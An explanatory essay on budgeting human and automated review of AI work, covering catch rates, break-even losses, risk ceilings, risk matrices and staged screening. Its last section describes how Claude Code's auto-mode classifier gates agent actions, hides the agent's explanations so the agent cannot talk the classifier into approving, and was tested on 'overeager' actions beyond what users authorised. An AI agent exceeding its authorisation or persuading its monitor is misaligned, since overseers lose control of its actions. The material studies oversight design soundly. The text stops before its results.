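A mistake can cost more when it spreads. A wrong summary costs $5 if one employee reads it and has to ring the customer again, but $500 if staff copy it into a help page and 100 customers follow the bad advice. Reviewing a summary that feeds the help page would be worth $15, more than twice the cost of the review, so the company should treat these summaries as a separate stream.

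Reversibility, by contrast, makes a review worth less. Suppose engineers can undo a bad code change within minutes, which cuts the loss from $20,000 to $2,000. The review is now worth $30, which no longer covers its $60 cost. Spending money on ways to undo changes may therefore do more good than spending it on reviewers. But undoing a change helps only if someone notices the problem in time, so the estimated loss should include any damage done before then.

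### Measuring error rates and catch rates

A larger random audit measures the error rate more precisely. If an audit of 200 refunds finds 4 errors, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. An audit of 1,000 refunds that finds 20 errors narrows the range to between 1.2% and 3.1%. The smaller audit's range extends just past 4.8%, the error rate at which reviewing refunds becomes worth the cost, so only the larger audit is enough to show that reviews aren't worthwhile.

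Error rates are harder to measure in small streams. The company runs only 50 infrastructure commands a month, and after 100 without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%. That figure also assumes the cases are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, because software that reads one correctly will probably read them all correctly.

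Auditors miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of errors a company finds is the number of tasks times the error rate times the chance that somebody notices. The invented company makes 9 bad code changes a month, and its reviewers find 4 or 5. If rushed reviewers caught only a quarter, they would find about 2, and the monthly figures would suggest that the AI had improved. To avoid this, the company can divide the error rate it observes by the auditors' catch rate.

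The company can measure a catch rate by planting known errors among real work and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted errors can also help keep reviewers attentive. If reviewers find 20 of 40 planted bugs, the catch rate is 50%, with a plausible range of about 34% to 66%. Even at 34%, a code review would be worth $204, more than three times its cost, so the company doesn't need to plant more bugs before deciding.

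The hard part is planting the right errors. Obvious ones make reviewers look better than they are. Bugs from past incidents are realistic, and Anthropic used such bugs to test its automated code review. But these bugs have already got past at least one check, so measuring on them probably understates the catch rate for errors in general.

Reviewers' expectations also affect the result. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested an AI reviewer on briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings, at an error rate Lijo controlled. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one AI model, so its numbers don't carry over to people. But human reviewers who know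 they are being tested may also check harder than usual, so it is safer to plant errors without announcing the date.

### How long a review should take

A catch rate applies only to reviews of a particular length. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

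Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first minutes of a review find the most errors and that some errors would survive a review of any length. If so, a review should continue until another minute costs more than the loss it prevents. Suppose an extra 15 minutes on a code change raised the catch rate from 50% to 54%. The extra time would prevent $24 of loss and cost $20, so it would be worthwhile. If another 15 minutes would raise the catch rate only to 56%, it would prevent $12 of loss for the same $20, so the reviewer should stop after the first 15.

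Lijo models a reviewer who chooses the length of each review in this way, knows the AI's error rate, and has the same chance of finding an error in each minute of looking. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster, but the share of tasks that go out with an error stays the same because the reviewer checks less. That share falls only once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

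In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error loses the company 600 minutes. Checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI is below that rate, the company needs 352 audited drafts with no errors. Under other assumptions about how reviewers find errors, the share of errors they miss is only approximately constant, but the company still needs audits before it can stop checking.

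### When the loss is a guess

Companies often have no good estimate of the loss an error would cause. They can instead calculate how large that loss would have to be to justify the review. This break-even loss is the cost of the review divided by the product of the error rate and the catch rate.

| Stream | Assumed loss | Break-even loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $5 | $222 | None; a review costs more than the loss |
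| Refunds | $200 | $476 | 4.8% |
| Code changes | $20,000 | $4,000 | 0.6% |
| Infrastructure commands | $1,000,000 | $13,333 | 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000 |

Engineers don't need to agree on whether a bad code change costs $10,000 or $50,000 to make this decision, because both figures are well above $4,000.

Ranges help when several numbers are uncertain at once. Suppose the error rate, the catch rate and the loss could each be three times too high or too low. In the least favourable case for review, an infrastructure review is still worth $111, nearly three times its cost. In the most favourable case, with a perfect reviewer, a summary review is worth only $2.25. Those two decisions therefore hold across the whole range. But a refund review could be worth as much as $36 and a code review as little as $11, so better data could change the decision for those two streams.

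People who can't give a percentage for the error rate may be able to choose a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists likelihood bands ten times apart, with everyday examples. Rolling a six is in the band above 1 in 10, and a natural pregnancy with triplets is in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Intuition about likelihood can still be wrong. The list places a straight flush in a likelier band than four of a kind, although four of a kind is more than 15 times as likely.

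Break-even analysis is an established method in US regulation. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. The expected costs were $546 million to $620 million, and on most reasonable assumptions the benefits that officials could price fell short by at least $200 million. The rule was therefore worthwhile only if the remaining benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, made up the shortfall. Sunstein suggests looking for an upper or lower bound on the missing value, or for a similar case that already has a price. If neither exists, officials should state which facts they lack and what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile.

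In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) accepts that the method can help but doubts that people who can't estimate a risk can put reliable bounds on it, since they may leave out unlikely, disastrous outcomes. Farber also objects to asking only whether the harm will more likely than not exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a loss far above that point may justify the cost.

An estimate that is too pessimistic is better than one that is too optimistic, because unnecessary checking wastes a few minutes at a time, whereas a missed error can waste hours. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its real value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its real value loses only 7 minutes. Both figures apply when the real error rate is well above the level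 at which checking stops being worthwhile. The same arithmetic holds when the reviewer misjudges the loss from an error.

### Why averages mislead for rare disasters

The $1,000,000 loss for an infrastructure error is an average, which very different patterns of loss could produce. Every bad command might cost about $1 million, or 99 in 100 might cost $10,000 each for a short outage while the hundredth destroys the customer database and costs $99 million.

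In the second case, the company would probably get the average wrong. It has about three bad commands a year, so it would take more than three years to have ten, and even then there is a 90% chance that the $99 million error would not have happened. The average recorded loss would then be $10,000, which would make a review worth $30, less than its $40 cost. A careful manager who followed the data would cancel the reviews. Farber describes the same problem in government, where an agency that approves similar projects for years without an accident becomes more confident that the risk is negligible.

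The catch rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of all bad commands but never the kind that destroys the database, because those commands look like routine maintenance. The review would then save only about $30 on average, not $3,000. The company should therefore plant some errors of the most expensive kind and report their catch rate separately.

Company-wide averages are worse still. The AI in the example makes mistakes in about 4.4% of its tasks, nearly all of them in summaries. If an update halved the errors in summaries and tripled those in infrastructure commands, the overall error rate would fall to 2.4%. The company would save $1,250 a month on summaries but lose an extra $500,000 on infrastructure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* proves that any weighted average of scores can hide a failure like this. It proposes separate limits on critical kinds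 of error, which a system must meet however well it does elsewhere.

The break-even rule uses only the average loss, so even when that average is correct, it treats a 1% chance of losing $99 million as about the same as a certain loss of $1 million. A company with $20 million in the bank would survive losing $1 million but not $99 million.

### Risk tolerance as a ceiling

An organisation can most usefully express its risk tolerance for disasters as a maximum acceptable probability. This limit applies even if further checking would fail the break-even rule.

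In the simpler case, every bad infrastructure command costs $1 million. The company runs 600 commands a year, and without review it has a 95% chance of at least one such loss. Review cuts the expected number of bad commands that go through from 3 a year to 1.2, but the chance of at least one is still 70%. The review is worth 75 times what it costs, even though the company would probably still lose at least $1 million within the year.

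Suppose the directors will accept a 5% chance each year that a bad command gets through. Then at most about 0.05 of the 3 bad commands a year can get through, so oversight must catch 98.3% of them. It now catches 60%. The chemical plant's safety level was calculated the same way. Five reviewers for each command would catch 99% if their misses were independent, but people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. It would probably be better to prevent some errors, for example by blocking commands that delete live databases, or to reduce the loss with tested backups.

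The ceiling should cover the company as a whole, because two streams that each have a 5% chance of a disaster give it nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

Safety regulators use ceilings of this kind. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out those used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, generally unacceptable. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and costs and benefits carry more weight. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, the ceiling is 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. A company that treated its ceiling as a target would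 be misusing it.

AI developers seldom publish such numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how likely a harm is or how likely it is allowed to be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their policies and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer promised "acceptable" levels of risk in its framework without defining them.

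A company that only uses AI can set a more precise risk level for reviewers to use, such as at most a 5% chance a year of losing $1 million to an agent's command.

### Colour-coded risk matrices

Instead of this arithmetic, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The colour of each cell, usually green, amber or red, shows the priority. Some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

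Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found four faults in them:

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
- **Errors.** It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- **Poor allocation.** The categories are not a sound basis for dividing resources.
- **Ambiguity.** Two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

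A simple example reproduces the first two faults. Suppose a company counts error rates of 1% to 10% as medium likelihood and losses of $1,000 to $100,000 as medium severity. Summaries and refunds both have medium likelihood and low severity, so both are green, though the average loss per task is 16 times as high for refunds. A task with an error rate of 1.1% and a loss of $110,000 per error has medium likelihood and high severity, which most matrices colour red, and its average loss is $1,210. A task with an error rate of 9% and a loss of $90,000 per error is medium on both scales and therefore amber, but its average loss is $8,100, nearly seven times as much.

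Cox adds that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The invented company comes close to this, since its infrastructure commands have the lowest error rate and the largest loss.

Defenders of the matrix value it mainly as a way to focus attention. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it for quickly bringing the most significant issues to senior managers without swamping them with detail. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but replies that no tool ranks most hazards correctly, and that a matrix is meant to start a discussion, not to allocate resources. Talbot argues that most of the faults matter only when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot helped to build software that produces risk matrices, and so has an interest in defending them, but is candid about their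 limits. One example in the paper is a leaking pipe that rates as a low risk but is still worth fixing because a plumber costs so little.

For an oversight budget, that example supports Cox. A matrix leaves out the catch rate and the cost of the review, so its colours can't show whether the review is worth its cost. It may help a team decide which streams to measure first.

A company that keeps its matrix can at least label it better. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix did not always convey risks better than a short text, but people understood it better when its labels rose as steeply as the risks. For example, if each level is five times as likely as the one before, the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 work better than 1 to 5. The experiments did not test whether using a matrix leads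 to fewer accidents.

### Disagreement about what is risky

Different raters may judge the same action differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas label 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. One persona was cautious, one was pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. Turan measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

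| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.52 |
| Cautious and pragmatic | 0.42 |
| Pragmatic and compliance | 0.47 |
| Cautious and compliance | 0.71 |

The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled only 45. If a company sent every action not labelled safe to a reviewer, the reviewer would get 38 actions under the pragmatic persona and 80 under the cautious one.

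These figures are not an estimate of how far people would agree. Turan built in some of the disagreement by giving the personas different attitudes to risk, and deliberately chose many borderline actions. Human colleagues might agree more often than the personas if they share a written policy, or less often if they work in different departments. Turan treats the personas as a stand-in until someone repeats the exercise with people.

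The disagreement was mostly about how much risk to accept. A company can separate this kind of disagreement from disagreements about facts by asking raters for an error rate and a loss in dollars instead of a label. If one engineer puts the loss from a bad command at $20,000 and another at $2 million, records of past outages may show who is closer. If they agree on the loss but still disagree about whether the agent may run the command unreviewed, more data won't resolve it, and whoever set the company's risk tolerance has to decide.

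## Dividing a fixed budget among many tasks

By the break-even rule, the invented company should review all its code changes and infrastructure commands, which would take 250 hours a month. If its reviewers have only 200 hours, it has to skip some reviews that are worth their cost. To prevent as much loss as possible in that time, the company should compare reviews by the loss they prevent per hour.

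### Where the last hour should go

| Stream | Value of one review | Reviews per hour | Loss prevented per hour | Hours to review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $0.15 | 12 | $1.80 | 833 |
| Refunds | $2.80 | 12 | $33.60 | 167 |
| Code changes | $300 | 1.33 | $400 | 225 |
| Infrastructure commands | $3,000 | 2 | $6,000 | 25 |

Reviewing everything would take 1,250 hours, so 200 hours cover 16% of the work. The company could divide them in several ways:

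| Plan | Summaries | Refunds | Code changes | Commands | Loss prevented a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of every stream | 133 hours | 27 hours | 36 hours | 4 hours | $39,500 |
| Same hours for every stream | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours | 25 hours, 25 unused | $172,000 |
| Highest error rate first | 200 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | $360 |
| Most valuable hours first | 0 | 0 | 175 hours | 25 hours | $220,000 |

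The last plan covers every command and 233 of the 300 code changes. With the same reviewers and hours, it prevents more than five times as much loss as reviewing the same share of every stream.

No other plan does better, because the company could improve any other plan by moving hours between streams. If a reviewer spends an hour on refunds while some code changes go unread, moving that hour to code prevents $400 in losses instead of $33.60. The company can keep moving hours until the last hour prevents the same loss in every partly reviewed stream. This is the equal-marginal-value rule. Fully reviewed streams can have a higher value per hour because they have no work left to review, and unreviewed streams can have a lower one.

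In symbols, let *V*(*t*) be the loss that *t* hours of review prevent in a stream, and *V*′(*t*) the loss that the next hour would prevent. In the best plan there is one number *λ* for the whole company such that

- *V*′(*t*) = *λ* in every partly reviewed stream
- *V*′(*t*) ≥ *λ* in every fully reviewed stream
- *V*′(*t*) ≤ *λ* in every unreviewed stream.

This assumes that later hours in a stream never prevent more loss than earlier ones. In the table, every hour in a stream is worth the same, so only one stream ends up partly reviewed. Usually the value of an hour falls as reviewers work through a stream, because they can take the most valuable cases first. For example, the $200 loss from a wrong refund is an average over small and large refunds. If all refunds are equally likely to be wrong, an hour spent on $3,000 refunds prevents $504 of loss, more than an hour on code does. An hour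 on refunds of about $2,400 prevents the same loss as an hour on code, so reviewers should read refunds above that amount and spend the remaining time on code.

The ranking holds even with poor estimates, because an hour on code is worth 12 times as much as an average hour on refunds, and an hour on commands is worth 15 times as much as one on code. Small errors in the inputs would change the predicted saving but not the plan.

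### The shadow price

The number *λ* is called the shadow price. It is the extra loss that one more hour of review would prevent, given how the budget is now spent. For the invented company it is $400, because another hour would go to code changes. It would stay at $400 until the company had 250 hours, then drop to $33.60 once only refunds and summaries were left. (How many hours to buy in total is a separate decision.)

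With a fixed budget, the shadow price measures the value of a reviewer's time better than wages do. If five reviewers attend a one-hour meeting, the company pays $400 in wages, but the reviewers could have prevented $2,000 in losses in that time. A tool that cut a code review from 45 minutes to 35 without lowering the catch rate would let the same reviewers read all 300 changes and prevent another $20,000 in losses a month.

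The shadow price also affects how long a review should take. An extra 15 minutes on a code change prevented $24 of loss and cost $20 in wages, so it was worthwhile when the company could buy unlimited time. With only 200 hours, the reviewer would prevent $100 of loss by using those 15 minutes to start on an unread change instead.

Even the 45-minute review may be too long. Suppose a 20-minute review catches 35% of bad changes and another 25 minutes raises that to 50%. The first 20 minutes prevent loss at a rate of $630 an hour, and the next 25 at only $216 an hour. Reviewers could give all 300 changes the short review in 100 hours, then use the remaining 75 hours to complete the full review on 180 of them. This would prevent $79,200 of loss on code, compared with $70,000 from fully reviewing 233 changes and leaving the rest unread.

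A company can't always reassign its review hours. A contract might require it to check 5% of refunds, which takes 8.3 hours a month. Those reviews prevent $280 of loss, while the same time on code would prevent $3,333, so the requirement costs the company about $3,050 a month. A ceiling on the chance of a disaster also commits some hours in advance. The company first sets aside the hours it needs to stay under the ceiling, then allocates the rest according to how much loss they would prevent.

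### Ranking by stakes or by confidence

Many organisations rank tasks by something simpler, such as the size of the possible loss. This happens to give the right order in the example, but it fails if the most damaging errors are very rare or very slow to check. Suppose a new safeguard reduces bad infrastructure commands from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50,000. Each hour of reviewing commands would then prevent $24 of loss. A manager who ranks by stakes would still spend 25 hours reviewing commands and prevent $600 of loss, when the same hours spent reviewing code would prevent $10,000.

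Another common method sends reviewers the outputs the AI is least confident about. If the AI's confidence matched its real error rates, reviewers would spend all 200 hours on summaries and prevent $360 of loss. This method also ignores the reviewer's accuracy, since an output the AI is unsure about may be just as hard for a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this objection through earlier research.

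Confidence is more useful within a stream, where stakes and review time are similar. Suppose it separates the code changes into 150 with a 5% error rate and 150 with a 1% error rate. Reading the riskier half first raises the loss prevented on code from $70,000 to about $83,000.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested similar shortcuts on a smaller scale, asking which parts of a single judgement need a person. They used about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. The researchers then added human assessments of some aspects and trained a statistical model to predict the average score that each paper's reviewers gave it.

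With the AI's assessments alone, the predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding one well-chosen human assessment reduced the average error to less than 0.55 points. With two GPT models, two or three human assessments were enough to match predictions based on all ten. The paper's headline figure of 20–30% of the human information comes from this result. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose assessments were less accurate, it took four or five.

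The best rules chose aspects that mattered to the final score and that the AI's assessments could not already predict. Choosing by importance alone did worse, with an average error of 0.596 points compared with 0.523 for the best rule in one set of results using GPT-5-mini. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most also did worse, because a large disagreement may hardly affect the score. The first shortcut resembles ranking tasks by stakes, and the second resembles ranking them by confidence.

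In the same study, a fixed list of aspects did better than a list tailored to each paper, since 3,400 papers were too few to learn reliably which aspects to check in which paper. An organisation with a few thousand past cases should probably start with a fixed list too.

A language model extracted the "human" assessments in this experiment from finished reviews, so no reviewer did less work. Tan and colleagues call the result an offline approximation. Someone judging only a paper's originality may still need to read most of it, so 20–30% of the information could take far more than 20–30% of the time.

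### Measuring quality across tasks

The plan that prevents the most loss leaves summaries and nearly all refunds unread, so the company might not notice if the AI got worse at them. Refund reviews would become as valuable as code reviews if the refund error rate rose from 2% to about 24%. To detect such a change, the company needs people to check a random sample, and it has to decide how many human labels (each one a person's verdict on one case) to collect for each task.

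The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the classic answer in 1934. A task's difficulty, *A*, is the variance of its labels from case to case. The average of *n* labels then has a variance of *A* ÷ *n*, which measures its uncertainty. If each task has importance *w* and each of its labels costs *c*, the aim is to minimize the sum of *wA* ÷ *n* over all tasks while keeping the sum of *cn* within the budget.

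One more label reduces a task's term by about *wA* ÷ *n*², or *wA* ÷ (*cn*²) per dollar. As with hours of review, the budget is best spent when the last dollar does equal good everywhere. Setting this quantity equal across tasks gives the Neyman rule:

labels in proportion to √(weight × difficulty ÷ cost).

Because labels are assigned in proportion to the square root of difficulty, a task that is four times as difficult gets only twice as many labels. Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1, and the budget is 30 labels. The rule assigns them 20 and 10 labels, for a total uncertainty of 4/20 + 1/10 = 0.30. An even split gives 4/15 + 1/15 = 0.33, which is only 11% worse.

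The rule depends on each task's difficulty, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed an algorithm that learns the difficulties as labels come in. In their setting, an AI model predicts the answer in every case, people label a random sample, and the average gap between the labels and the predictions is used to correct the AI's overall average. A task's difficulty is the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions, so a task is easy if people mostly agree or if the AI predicts their differences well.

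The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect a few labels for every task (three in the experiments) and pair each with the AI's prediction for the same case.
2. Estimate each task's difficulty from these pairs and add a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when there are fewer labels.
3. Buy the next label for the task with the highest value of weight × (difficulty + margin) ÷ (cost × labels²).
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

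Without the margin, the algorithm might neglect a task whose first three labels happened to agree. Ye and colleagues proved that, with a more cautious margin, the gap between the algorithm's result and the ideal allocation shrinks roughly with the square of the budget.

In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, an even split left 36% more uncertainty than the ideal allocation, while the algorithm left 3.4% more. The algorithm matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. The researchers then tested it on real answers to 68 survey questions from more than 2,000 people, along with an AI model's predictions of what each person would say. In that test, the algorithm needed at most 4.5% fewer labels to match an even split.

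The main reason is that there was little to gain, since an even split on the real survey was only about 10% worse than the ideal. The ideal split assigns labels in proportion to the square root of difficulty, so the hardest question, which was ten times as difficult as the easiest, needed only about three times as many labels.

The algorithm also bought too few labels for some questions. Of the 68 questions, 25 had only two possible answers. If the early answers to one of these happened to agree, the algorithm rated the question as easy and bought fewer further labels for it while the estimate was still inaccurate. An even split was therefore more accurate below about 1,650 total labels, or 24 per question. When the researchers made the tasks differ in importance, cost and difficulty all at once, the algorithm's errors were up to 40% lower than those of an even split. For a small audit of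 similar tasks, an even split is simpler and probably just as good.

A related rule applies within a single task, when an AI model can rate every case and a person can rate only some. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of cases for the person to rate:

√((AI cost ÷ human cost) × (AI error ÷ (human variance − AI error))).

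The AI error is the average squared gap between the AI's and the person's ratings of the same case, and the human variance is how much the person's ratings vary across cases. If an AI rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one and the AI error is a fifth of the human variance, the person should rate 5% of cases. If the AI error is close to or above the human variance, the AI ratings are not worth using. The person should rate more of the cases that are harder for the AI, again in proportion to the square root of the AI error. If the AI is equally unreliable on all cases, choosing them this way is no better than choosing at random.

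Measuring quality and preventing harm can require very different plans. Suppose the invented company spends 20 hours estimating the error rate in all four streams and gives each estimate equal weight. For a yes-or-no question, the difficulty is the error rate times one minus the error rate. The Neyman rule assigns about 50 labels to summaries, 32 to refunds, 13 to code changes and 7 to infrastructure commands. Nearly half the labels go to summaries, which the loss-preventing plan leaves out.

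This happens because the rule treats an extra percentage point of uncertainty as equally bad in every stream. By that measure, a stream with very few errors is easy to estimate. But seven commands would probably contain no error whether the true rate was 0.5% or 2%, and at $1,000,000 per error that difference matters a lot. The company should therefore weight commands much more heavily.

### Matching cases to reviewers

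So far an hour of review has been worth the same whoever does it. In practice, reviewers are good at different things, and the best reviewer doesn't have time for everything. Suppose two reviewers can each take 100 cases, and there are 100 cases of forged documents and 100 of stolen identities. Their chances of being right are:

| | Forged documents | Stolen identities |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 95% | 90% |
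| Second reviewer | 90% | 60% |

The first reviewer is better at both kinds of case, so would get all 200 if each case went to the person most likely to be right. But if each reviewer can take only 100, the first should take the stolen identities, despite being more accurate on forged documents. Together they then get 180 cases right, compared with 155 under the opposite assignment.

Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF that makes such assignments. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each expert is to judge that case correctly. A solver then assigns each batch of cases together to keep the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's capacity. Earlier methods for several experts generally required every expert to have judged every training case. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision per case, which is what most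 companies have on record.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier decided the cases that an alert model had flagged. On average across the scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% compared with the other methods tested.

The gain is modest, and it may not carry over to real teams. The analysts' mistakes followed a formula that didn't account for how real people's attention falls over a shift. The test also forced the AI classifier to take about a tenth of the cases, so it measured how well the system matched cases to decision-makers, not how much work people should do.

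The batches also help with planning. Reviewers can't save idle time on Monday for Friday, so capacity has to be set for each day or shift. The invented company's 200 hours come to about 10 hours per working day. Thirty infrastructure commands arriving on one day would need 15 hours, so a monthly plan that covers every command will fail unless some of them can wait.

### When reviewers are not the only bottleneck

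An automated check can save reviewers' time, but it also sends some good work back to be redone. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this trade-off as a system of queues. AI workers produce drafts, an AI judge can screen them, and a person must approve each one before release. Drafts that fail either check go back to the AI workers.

In one of their examples, 30% of drafts are wrong. The judge has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so 91% of the drafts it passes are right. There are five AI workers and three judges, and a person reviews drafts at half the speed at which an AI worker produces them. The formulas in the paper give the share of drafts that the judge should screen:

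| Human reviewers | What is scarce | Share of drafts to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Reviewers | 100% |
| 7 | Reviewers and judges | 92% |
| 8 | Reviewers and AI workers | 65% |
| 9 | Reviewers and AI workers | 32% |
| 10 or more | AI workers | 0% |

With eight or nine reviewers, the company should screen fewer drafts even though the judges have time to spare. Each false alarm makes an AI worker redo a good draft, and the AI workers are already busy. Each scarce resource has its own shadow price, and a resource with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero. Once there are ten reviewers, saving their time is worth nothing in this model, but rework still uses the AI workers' limited time.

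The scarce resource also determines which tasks to screen. Lin and Zhang compare two tasks, one with a strict judge (90% catch rate, 15% false alarm rate) and one with a lenient judge (60% and 5%). When reviewers are scarce, the task with the strict judge should be screened first, because 95% of the drafts that judge passes are right, compared with 85% for the lenient one. When AI workers are scarce, the task with the lenient judge should come first, because only 16% of that judge's rejections are mistaken, compared with 28% for the strict one. Between these two cases, screening some of both tasks is best.

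A fixed computing budget should follow the same pattern, with more spent on judges when reviewers are few and more on AI workers as reviewers are added. Limiting the number of drafts in progress was also important in simulations. When AI workers started a new draft whenever they were free, queues often grew without limit, even if the right share of drafts went to the judge.

The results are theoretical and assume that human reviewers never make mistakes. The model therefore counts only approved drafts, not losses from errors that get through. If reviewers caught only 60% of wrong drafts and there were no judge, 12 of every 100 drafts would be wrong and still go out. If the judge screened every draft first, and its misses were independent of the reviewers', about 2.4 would. A company with plenty of reviewers might therefore still want the judge, despite the extra rework.

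## Using automated checks before human reviewers

Reviewing every refund isn't worthwhile at the invented company because the reviewer finds nothing wrong with 98 in every 100. An automated check can raise the share of reviews that find a problem by picking out the refunds most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the company adds a screen, such as a small AI model that compares each refund with the order and the refund policy. The screen flags 10% of refunds and catches 80% of the wrong ones. In an average month:

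| | Wrong | Correct | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 168 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 1,792 | 1,800 |
| All refunds | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Of the flagged refunds, 16% are wrong, compared with 2% of all refunds. Reviewing a flagged refund is therefore worth 16% × 70% × $200, or $22.40, compared with $2.80 for the average refund. Each review costs $6.67, and reviewing an unflagged refund is worth only about $0.62.

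### The cost and catch rate of a staged check

The average cost of a staged check is

cost per action = cheap check + flagged share × costly check.

If the screen costs 2 cents per refund, the total is $0.02 + 10% × $6.67, or about $0.69. Reviewing every refund would cost almost ten times as much.

An error has to get through both stages before anyone stops it, so

overall catch rate = first stage's catch rate × second stage's catch rate on what the first flagged.

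The overall false alarm rate is the product of the two false alarm rates in the same way. For refunds, the overall catch rate is 80% × 70%, or 56%. Reviewing everything would catch 70%, but at a much higher cost:

| Plan | Loss prevented a month | Cost a month | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refund | $5,600 | $13,333 | –$7,733 |
| Screen, then review the flagged 10% | $4,480 | $1,373 | +$3,107 |

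The second rate in the formula applies only to flagged cases. Reviewers may catch more than 70% of the errors in flagged refunds if the screen mostly finds obvious ones, or less than 70% if it mostly finds subtle ones. The company should therefore measure the reviewers' catch rate again once the screen is running.

Even a perfect reviewer could not raise the overall catch rate above 80%, because nobody reads the refunds that the screen passes. Those refunds contain so few errors that an audit of 200 would find fewer than one on average. Planting known errors is a quicker way to measure what the screen misses.

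The best setting for the screen depends on how scarce reviewers are. Reviewing flagged refunds prevents about $269 of loss an hour, compared with $400 for code reviews, so with only 200 reviewer hours, the company should keep reading code. But suppose a stricter setting flags 5% of refunds and catches 60% of the errors. Reviewing those 100 refunds prevents about $403 an hour, slightly more than code. The looser setting flags another 100 refunds, which contain 8 errors. Reviewing each of these refunds prevents an average of $11.20 of loss, enough to cover the reviewer's wages but not to justify taking time from code.

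### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, replaces most of the requests with automated checks. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, run freely. So do actions that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule.
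2. Edits to files inside the project also run freely, because version control keeps the old versions and people can review the changes later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier before it takes effect. This group includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the company pays for reasoning on only a small share of them.

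The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Adding the explanations and contents made the results worse in tests. When the classifier received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

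Anthropic measured the error rates on ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, on real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

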